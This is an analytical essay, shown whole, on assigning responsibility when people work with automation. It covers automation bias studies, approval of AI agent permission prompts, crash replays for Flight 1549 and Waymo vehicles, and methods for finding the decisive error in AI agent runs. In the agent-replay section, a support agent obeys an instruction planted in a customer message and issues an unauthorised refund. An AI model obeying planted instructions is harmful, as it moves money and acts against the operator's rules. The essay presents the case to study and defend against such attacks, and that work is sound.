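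### What experiments have measured

To use these limits, an investigator needs an experiment in which some people work without the machine. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran one with 359 people and seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. They had 121 people work alone and let the other 238 consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others. People working alone got 45.8% of the answers right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty.

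People who consulted the faulty chatbot followed it 79.8% of the time, but this doesn't show how often it misled them, because many people reach the tempting wrong answer without help. The error rate was 54.2% for people working alone and 68.5% for people who had the faulty chatbot available, so the chatbot caused between 21% and 67% of the second group's errors. The share was presumably higher among those who consulted it, since the group left it unused on nearly half of the puzzles where it was faulty.

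Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong. An investigator should not take a witness's certainty as a sign that the witness judged independently.

Another approach is to record each person's answer before they see the machine's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians, who answered dermatology questions alone and then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 128 final answers that were wrong, 105 had been wrong before the physician saw the assistant's. Without the first answers, no one could have told those 105 from the other 23.

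In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them and abandoned it in 17. In 15 of those 17, the physician had judged that at least one cited source supported the assistant's wrong answer. These physicians did look at other evidence, and it misled them, so "automation bias" is a poor description of their errors.

A recorded first answer comes closest to showing what a person would have decided without the advice. But people may defend an answer because they have committed to it, which would make the advice look less influential than it is in ordinary work. People also change their minds on their own, and the study had no group that reconsidered without advice.

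Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Several experiments with more dramatic results compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The most experienced readers got 82.3% right when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Each drop combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of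 the help that right advice would have given.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Physicians whose chatbot gave wrong diagnoses in three of six cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose chatbot made no errors. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show how many of the errors the physicians would have made anyway.

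At the other extreme, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists' adoption of wrong AI output caused harm in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so harm followed in about one in ten of the cases where it could have. An investigator needs this second rate, because investigators are called in only after something has gone wrong. The 0.2% is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

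### Approving an agent's requests

When an AI agent asks a person for permission, a useful question is what the person would have done if the same request had come with more information on the screen, or earlier in the day. Asking what they would have done without the request makes no sense, because there would have been nothing to approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence that they approve prompts carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which is stronger evidence.

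Anthropic also reports a direct test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check. The testers may also have been less careful than people at work, because none of their own files were at stake. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were the same throughout.

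The content of the prompt also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke a rule the user had set. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when shown a short description of the action, and 24.2% when shown a display that restated the rule and linked the request to the agent's earlier steps. If the groups were otherwise alike, the limits above imply that the missing information caused at least 56% of the unsafe approvals on the short prompt. However, each group had only 20 people, and those with the fuller display also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, so some of the improvement may be due to general caution.

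Real prompts often resemble the short version. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

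A long run of approvals is weak evidence that someone trusted the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would at least need to know what was on the screen and for how long.

### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

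Someone may follow a machine too often, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. People often describe such failures as too much trust in machines, but *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that following the machine too often can be the smaller part of the problem.

Suppose a reviewer and a machine disagree in 100 cases. The machine is right in 60 and the reviewer in 40, and the available information is enough to tell which. The reviewer follows the machine in 70 cases, and the machine is right in 45 of them. The reviewer overrules the machine in the other 30 and is right in 15. The final decision is therefore correct in 60 cases, the same number as if the reviewer had always followed the machine.

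Guo and colleagues split the 40 lost points by asking how well someone could have done while still following the machine 70 times. Such a person could follow it in all 60 cases where it was right and in 10 where it was wrong, and would score 90. The 10 points between 100 and 90 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often. The 30 points between 90 and 60 are the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. In symbols,

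$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0},$$

where $R$ is the best possible score, $R^m$ the best score at the reviewer's actual rate of following the machine, $B$ the reviewer's score, and $R_0$ the score from always following whichever party is better overall. Here the losses are 25% and 75%.

A later analysis re-examined an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People followed it more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it.

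Telling staff to trust the machine less after an accident may fix only a small part of the problem. Staff would gain more from information about when the machine is likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians. Some saw only a chatbot's recommendations, while others also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The physicians given the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the trial can't show which addition helped.

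An investigator can't tell from a single event whether the person generally trusted the machine too much or relied on it at the wrong moment. Telling these apart requires data on many decisions by people whose own first answers are on record.

### Judging after the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew at the time. If two clerks both approve their agents' requests without reading them, only the one whose agent deletes a client's folder will look reckless. The investigator also sees the harmful request by itself and knows what it led to, whereas the clerk may have seen it after 50 harmless ones.

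The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board in 2009, shows how different an event can look to the people inside it. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning that they no longer produced enough lift. Every pilot learns to recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts how the nose rose so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again, so the correct action brought the warning back.

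One safeguard against both biases is the substitution test, in which investigators ask whether someone with the same training, information and workload would have done the same. The test changes the person but keeps the machine's output, so its result can differ from the probability of necessity, which is estimated for the same person without that output. If 60% of comparable reviewers err after the same advice, the reviewer's mistake was ordinary, but the test doesn't show whether the advice was misleading or the case was hard.

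The test is weak when a whole workforce works under bad conditions. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved the dangerous command, so any one of them would pass. This is fair to the individual, but if the inquiry stops there, it finds only that nobody did anything unusual, and the next person will make the same mistake. The test also treats common behavior as the standard, which would excuse the drivers who passed the school bus in Austin. When someone passes the test, the investigator should next look at what everyone in that position shared, such as the screen, the workload or the number of prompts.

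### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the person nearest the accident, even if that person had much less control than the designers and managers who set up the system.

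News coverage is part of the reason people blame operators for errors that machines induce. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

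Another reason Elish gives is that US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software controls it for most of the flight. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, no part of the machine has officially failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

Some operators, though, really are negligent. The safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash, for instance, was glancing down at her lap shortly before the car hit a pedestrian. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island helped to cause the accident and made it worse. Two well-chosen accidents also cannot show how often blame is misplaced, and Elish gives a case where the operators were not blamed. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed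 the computer, but only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to take the blame immediately after a well-publicised accident. The magazine headline that blamed human error in Austin also came before any finding of cause.

The argument and the reply are compatible, because whether an operator was negligent depends on facts that an investigator can check. These include whether the operator had the necessary information, enough time to use it, and the authority to stop the machine, and whether stopping it would have worked. A clerk who reads a clear warning, is in no hurry, and can refuse, but still approves a deletion, deserves blame however bad the software is.

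People who turn the permission prompts off are harder to judge. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. These users had the time and authority to keep the checks, but some chose such a mode because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another option, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, although it takes effort to maintain. A user who had a working sandbox and ignored it has a weaker excuse than one whose employer provided only the prompts.

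## Re-running an accident with a different driver, pilot or system

Investigators applying the substitution test usually rely on judgement to decide whether a comparable person would have done the same. If the records are detailed enough, they can instead put a comparable person, or a computer model of one, into a simulation of the event. This is a form of counterfactual replay, which means re-running a recorded event with one element changed to see whether the outcome changes. Investigators first have to reconstruct what happened, such as how fast a car was going and when it braked. Any mistakes in the reconstruction carry over into the replay, which also relies on an assumption about what someone else would have done.

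In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) reconstructed 38 near-crashes from American roads in which another car cut in front of a volunteer's car and the volunteer braked in time. They used the speed record and front-camera video from the volunteer's car, marking the other car's position by hand. They checked the reconstructed distances against radar readings where available, and the timing of the lane change against the video. They then removed the volunteer's braking, so that the car continued at a constant speed, and used a driver model to determine when it would brake.

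They also ran every event with nobody braking, and 14 of the 38 still ended without a crash. Without this baseline, they would have wrongly credited any driver model with avoiding a crash in those 14 events.

The last step is to repeat the run while varying whatever the records leave uncertain, such as the exact speed or the reaction time, and to report the range of outcomes. A single run is not enough, because a difference of a tenth of a second might have changed its outcome.

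### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese less than two minutes after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB wanted to know whether the aircraft could have reached a runway at LaGuardia or at Teterboro in New Jersey instead.

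In April 2009 investigators re-ran the flight in an Airbus simulator in Toulouse. They programmed the simulator with the wind, temperature and weight of the real flight, and pilots took over just before the engines failed. The investigators discarded five of the 20 attempts because of poor data or simulator faults. In the other 15, the pilots turned towards an airport immediately, and eight of those attempts (53%) ended in a successful landing.

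| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13, immediate turn | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22, immediate turn | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19, immediate turn | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia 13, turn after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

The 35-second delay accounted for the time a crew needs to recognise how much thrust it has lost and decide what to do. The pilots in the other runs didn't need that time because the investigators had briefed them fully. On the real flight, the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, which neither pilot could have known was impossible.

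The 53% figure therefore bears on whether the aircraft had enough height and speed to glide to a runway. It doesn't show how often a competent crew taken by surprise would have reached one. On the day the board presented its findings, MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that the tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back safely. Airbus was more careful, calling a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" and saying that the pilots had made the right decision.

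A delay would matter because the aircraft descended from a peak of about 3,060 feet to 1,650 feet in 40 seconds. But a single failed run cannot establish a success rate, since one failure would be unsurprising even if half of all delayed returns succeeded. The board relied on that run in concluding that ditching in the river "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". A stronger argument available to it was that nearly half of the pilots who knew exactly what was coming still failed to land, and that a direct return to LaGuardia would have taken the aircraft over Manhattan.

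The investigators also had pilots practise the ditching in a simulator. Airbus had assumed a very shallow descent when it certified the A320 for landing on water, and the investigators set a target angle of 0.5 degrees. Sullenberger had come down at 3.4 degrees, and the impact broke open the rear of the fuselage. In 11 of the 12 usable simulator runs, the pilots came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who used a special technique. These results make Sullenberger's landing look ordinary and the certification figure unrealistic, although the landing would look like a piloting error if it were compared with that figure alone.

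Pilots who know what is coming should do better than a crew taken by surprise. If they fail, that is strong evidence that nobody should have expected the real crew to succeed, but their success is only weak evidence that the crew could have done the same. The ditching runs are therefore more informative about the captain's conduct than the better-known attempts to reach a runway.

### Modelled drivers

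Road investigators usually use a model of a driver rather than a panel of real drivers, and the choice of model can decide the result. UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input. It classes dangerous situations as preventable or unpreventable according to whether a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would have avoided the collision. In one of the regulation's two models, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking, then 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared).

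Suppose a car meets an obstacle 35 metres ahead. If its speed is $v$, the driver's reaction time is $t$, and braking takes $b$ seconds to build up evenly to its full value $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \left(vb - \frac{ab^2}{6}\right) + \frac{(v - ab/2)^2}{2a}.$$

The three terms are the distances covered before braking starts, while the braking force builds up, and at full braking. The regulation's driver has a reaction time of 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 seconds.

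| Speed | Reaction time | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.15 s | 32.7 m | stops 2.3 m short |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 37.6 m | hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 1.5 s | 28.0 m | stops 7 m short |

If an automated car hits this obstacle at 50 km/h, the regulation's driver would have avoided the collision, so by that standard the car has done worse than a person. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, which is not slow for someone who isn't expecting a hazard, would also have hit it. The result changes at a reaction time of 1.31 seconds. If an investigator knows only that the reaction time was between 1.0 and 1.8 seconds, with every value equally likely, the driver stops in time in 39% of runs. That percentage is a better finding than a verdict of preventable or unpreventable. The bottom row shows that slowing down by 10 km/h beforehand more than makes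 up for the slower reaction.

Real drivers do not match the regulation's models closely. None of the volunteers crashed in the 38 near-crashes. When Olleja and colleagues replaced them with the 1.15-second driver model, it braked later than they had in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, with a median delay of half a second. It also crashed three times, each time when the other car was cutting in quickly. The model starts to react only when the other car has drifted a set distance from the centre of its lane, and its reaction time is the same however fast that car is moving sideways.

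The regulation's second model, which predicts where the other car is heading, never crashed. But it braked a median of 0.7 seconds before the volunteers did, and once for a car that was still two lanes away. The volunteers were not especially skilled, as two thirds were under 35. An investigator who used the slower model could excuse an automated car for a crash that ordinary people avoid, while one who used the faster model could fault it for a crash that no person would have prevented. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) also found that the estimated chance that an attentive driver could prevent a collision depended strongly on the driver model.

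Waymo has its own reference driver, which it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its reaction time is not fixed. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes it as a straight line fitted to the behaviour of human drivers who were watching the road,

$$t = \alpha + \beta r,$$

where $r$ is the time the danger takes to develop. A driver reacts sooner to a car that swerves than to one that drifts, which the regulation's slower model leaves out. Changing $\alpha$ is roughly equivalent to choosing a quicker or slower percentile of the population, so one number sets how hard the benchmark is to beat. Waymo says that it sets this number to keep the remaining risk acceptable.

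### The machine in the driver's place

Software can also replace a person who crashed. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this for Waymo with 72 fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software replaced the driver who had started the crash in 52 simulations, and a driver who had to respond in 39.

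Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes simulations of real crashes in which the company's software replaced one of the drivers. When it replaced the driver who had started the crash, the software avoided every crash. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any driver who stops at red lights will avoid a crash that began when someone ran one. When it replaced the responding driver, the software prevented 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the rest, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

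Even the responder results compare the software with the actual drivers, who may have been tired or looking at a phone. A follow-up compared it with NIEON instead, using only the 16 simulated conflicts that needed an emergency response. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), the software avoided 12 of these crashes (75%) and NIEON avoided 10 (62.5%). The software also cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON by 84%. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) add in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that the software had the lower injury risk in every simulated event.

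The software avoided only two more of the 16 crashes than the modelled driver did. Its consistently lower injury risk is better evidence that it responded faster or braked better. Waymo has since updated the software tested in both studies, so the results may not apply to the cars now on the road.

*CrashAgent* (2025) presents a system that automates this process. It rebuilds a crash from the text and diagram of an official report, analyses who was responsible, and generates a version in which one car behaves differently and the collision doesn't happen. This could save investigators a lot of time, but they can nearly always create a version without the collision. In one of the crashes the system rebuilt, a car hit a deer that it would have missed if it had been going slowly enough. Such a version shows that some driver could have avoided the crash, but not that a competent driver would have.

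### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road from behind a large SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the Waymo's speed as 17 mph and describes the child's injuries as minor. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

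Five days later, Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) compared the collision with a modeled one in which a human was driving. The car had braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model begins too late, because a careful and competent driver would already have slowed down in the chaos of a school drop-off, where a child appearing from between cars is an ordinary event. Waymo's model, NIEON, cannot test this. It inherits whatever the automated car was doing before the conflict began, according to the company's summary page for the study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*. The modelled human in Santa Monica therefore approached at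 the Waymo's 17 mph, so any lack of caution in that speed affected both sides of the comparison.

Waymo's figures allow a rough check of how much this matters. Assuming full braking at 0.774 g, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres, so the modelled driver began braking 1.2 metres before the point of contact. Stopping from 12 mph takes 1.9 metres, which is 0.7 metres more. But a car at 12 mph travels 2.2 metres less per second than one at 17 mph, so it would make up that difference in the first third of a second of the driver's reaction time. If the child had come into view at the same distance, an attentive human approaching at 12 mph would have stopped in time. At 15 mph, the same driver would probably still have hit the child, though at a lower speed.

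Both replays are sound under their own assumptions about approach speed. Waymo's software probably did better than an attentive person would have at the same approach speed, but a person who approached more slowly could have done better than the software. Which replay is relevant to judging the car's conduct depends on how fast a careful driver would have been going. Simulation cannot determine that speed, because it is a standard of care. NHTSA opened its own evaluation to examine whether the car had exercised appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

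The narrower model suits engineering because it isolates one skill, emergency response, and measures it cleanly, whereas "careful" means different things to different people. Investigators should re-run the accident with several reference drivers, including one who slows down near schools, and state which findings hold for all of them.

### Other people's reactions and the owner's model

Most of these replays change only one party's behaviour. In the 38 near-crashes, the other car completed its recorded path whatever the modelled driver did, and the procedure in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) also keeps the other vehicle on a predetermined path. Real people would sometimes have braked, swerved or waited. As in the bodyguard and assassin example, changing one act can change the acts that follow it.

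The problem is more serious when the other party would have had more time to react. A child who runs out from behind an SUV a second before impact has little chance to respond to a car that brakes slightly sooner. If the replay slows the car a whole block earlier, the child might see it and wait, or cross before it arrives. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a two-stage method for cases in which a human operator had taken over from Waymo's software. Waymo first simulated what the software would have done, then modelled other road users' reactions only if their paths overlapped with the car's.

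Modelling those reactions makes a replay more realistic but adds assumptions. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a system whose simulated drivers notice and respond to danger. Like drivers in real crashes, they brake harder as the collision approaches, whereas two other generators mostly make the other car accelerate into the conflict. Matching the general pattern of real crashes is useful for testing automated cars, but it cannot show how a particular driver would have reacted. An investigator should run the replay both with and without reactions, and be wary if the verdict changes.

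The party with the most to gain from a simulation often runs it. In the Santa Monica case, Waymo owned the car, the recordings, the driving software and the model of the human driver. It published a single figure for that driver, 14 mph, without a range or a reaction time. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that Waymo should share the video, including what the child was doing before coming into view.

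A re-run can be accurate even when the company involved owns the model or simulator. The company often has the only working copy of its software and knows it best, and Waymo says that its human model has passed peer review. The flight 1549 trials also took place on Airbus's premises, in its own simulator, but the NTSB ran them, and Airbus, the airline, a pilots' union and the French accident investigation authority all took part. Airbus and the union had different interests in whether the pilots could have done better, so each had a reason to object to a setting that favoured the other. An outside engineer could check Waymo's 14 mph figure in a similar way if given the video, the distance at which the child came into view and the modelled driver's reaction time, and could then repeat the run at other approach speeds.

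## Replaying an AI agent's run with one step changed

An AI agent's run is in some ways easier to replay than a car crash, because the trace records what the agent read and did, and a computer can repeat the run hundreds of times. But agents behave partly at random. The same agent in the same position may act differently next time, so a single re-run shows only one of the ways the run could have gone.

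### Which step was the error

A decisive error is a step in a failed run whose correction alone would have led to success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it formally. Let a run consist of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, with $Z = 1$ if the run succeeds and $Z = 0$ if it fails. Keep everything before step $t$ as it was, replace $a_t$ with a corrected action, and let the agents continue from there to produce a new run $\tilde\tau_t$. Step $t$ is a decisive error if the new run succeeds. Several steps may qualify, so benchmarks usually look for the earliest:

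$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tilde\tau_t) = 1\,\}.$$

An agent often decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a customer's message containing a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The third step moved the money, but only because of the decision made in the second. A developer who repaired only the refund call would still have an agent that obeys instructions planted in messages.

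Blocking the refund call at the third step would also have saved the money, so that step is a decisive error too, and the rule selects the second step only because it came earlier. But the rule can select a step that is too early. If the agent had passed the customer to a human instead of looking up the order, there would have been no refund either, yet looking up the order was not a mistake. Someone therefore has to judge which steps fell short of a standard before applying the formula.

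*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a step as decisive only if it makes success impossible. Of 596 failed runs in which an agent served simulated airline or retail customers, only 66 (11.1%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. Correcting a single step might well have saved those runs, even though no step made success impossible. An investigator who reports a "decisive" step should therefore state which definition applies.

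### Finding the step by reading the trace

The easiest way to look for a decisive error is to ask an AI model to find it in the trace. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, tests how well this works. It contains 126 failed runs by automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 by a hand-built team, and experts agreed on the responsible agent and step for each run (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*). According to Shah, the best method at first identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

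Results have improved a good deal since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked five recent commercial models to find the error. Liao and colleagues had an older model, GPT-4o, map how errors spread from step to step before choosing one. Jin and colleagues trained a small program to find the error from another model's internal states.

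| Right step named on Who&When | Automatically assembled teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, best model on each set | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The order of the rows means little because the test was small. Zheng and colleagues' scores for the hand-built team differ in steps of 3.6 points, which implies about 28 test runs, so their best model beat the next by only one run. The gain over 14% is much too large to come from chance, but the best models still name the wrong step in about half of the shorter runs and most of the longer ones.

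These scores measure agreement with the experts' labels, which a program can sometimes match without analyzing the failure. On three sets of runs that Naagarajan and Streif tested, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. When they counted only failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the rule did little better than chance. This is much less of a problem on Who&When, where the best rule of this kind scores 12% on one set and 16% on the other.

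*Who&When Pro* (2026) uses errors planted at known steps instead of the experts' opinion. It contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the first part of a successful run, inserting an error and letting the run fail. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, identified the planted step 33.3% of the time when it processed the whole run at once and 63.6% of the time when it went through the run step by step. Their own program reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the benchmark.

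The 91.4% may overstate how well the program would do on a real incident. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the planted errors leave clues. In 310 of 311 runs from one of the benchmark's agents, the written reasoning stops at the faulty step, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is almost never wrong. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, those models lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which didn't have this training, scored only 56% to 59% on the original runs. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were also tested on the altered runs and lost at most 9 points.

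On a different benchmark, a simple program that reads only the words of the current step found 65.7% of planted errors and 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found similar shares of each, 48.1% and 54.5%. An organisation choosing a tool for real incidents should ask for its score on natural failures.

### Redrawing a step many times

Shah's paper presents Causal Agent Replay, software that changes one step of an agent's run and then runs the agent again. The software treats the run as a structural causal model. At step $k$, the agent is in a state $s_k$, which consists of its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. The agent samples an action $a_k$ from a probability distribution that depends on $s_k$. The tool returns a result $o_k$, which becomes part of the next state. When the run ends, a user-supplied function scores the outcome from 0 to 1.

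The investigator can intervene in five ways:

| Intervention | What changes at step $k$ | A question it could answer about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | the same agent decides again from the same state | How likely was this decision? |
| Action | the investigator chooses the action | What if the agent had read the refund policy first? |
| Observation | the investigator replaces the tool's result | What if the order record had shown an earlier refund? |
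| Context | the investigator edits the message history | What if the planted instruction had not been there? |
| Policy | a different model takes over from this step | Would another model have issued the refund? |

Resampling is the basis for finding the responsible step. The software keeps every step before $k$ as recorded, has the agent decide again at $k$, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times and reports the proportion of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. Suppose that 20 repeats for each step of the refund case gave these results (the numbers are invented):

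| Step redrawn | Runs that still ended in a refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 8 of 20 |
| 2. Decide to refund | 8 of 20 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 20 of 20 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 20 of 20 |

The harmless lookup in step 1 appears to matter as much as the decision in step 2, because redrawing step 1 also redraws every later step and so gives the agent another chance at the decision. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is step 2, which Shah calls the point of commitment because deciding again after it no longer saves the run.

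The step the rule selects can depend on how many repeats the investigator runs. Even if all 20 runs end in a refund, the true chance of avoiding the refund by redrawing step 3 could be as high as 16%. If the agent would back out at step 3 once in 50 tries, a few hundred repeats would make that small effect clear, and the rule would then select the step that executed the refund. Investigators can avoid this by deciding beforehand how large an effect must be to count.

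Redrawing one step at a time also misleads when two steps cause a failure only in combination. To handle such cases, the software estimates Shapley values by adding steps to the recorded set in random orders and re-running the agent each time. In Shah's test, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step.

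The estimates added up to 0.909, and the exact total is $1 - q^2 = 0.91$. If $q$ is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong again, it must be 0.3, and redrawing both steps gives a bad outcome in 9% of runs. Redrawing one step at a time would give an effect of 0.91 for the first step, because the second is redrawn with it, and 0.70 for the second. These add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect of 0.91. The Shapley values avoid this double counting.

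Shah validated the method only on small synthetic models with a known cause built in. These tests show that the calculations are right, but they cannot show how well the method works on a long run by a real agent, where tools fail, steps interact in many ways and nobody knows the true cause.

### Testing a correction

Other methods replace the original action with a better one instead of resampling it. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses replay to produce training data. It substitutes correct actions in failed runs to find the step to blame, plants errors in other runs, and trains a small model on the results. That model scored 37.3% and 20.7% on the two parts of Who&When. DoVer, a debugging method from 2025, tests a suspected cause directly by editing a plan or message at a saved step and resuming the run from there.

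Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a control, which makes their results easier to interpret. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and stock. When an agent fails, a second model reads the trace and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference in success rates:

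$$\text{causal repair} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{replacement}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{original action}).$$

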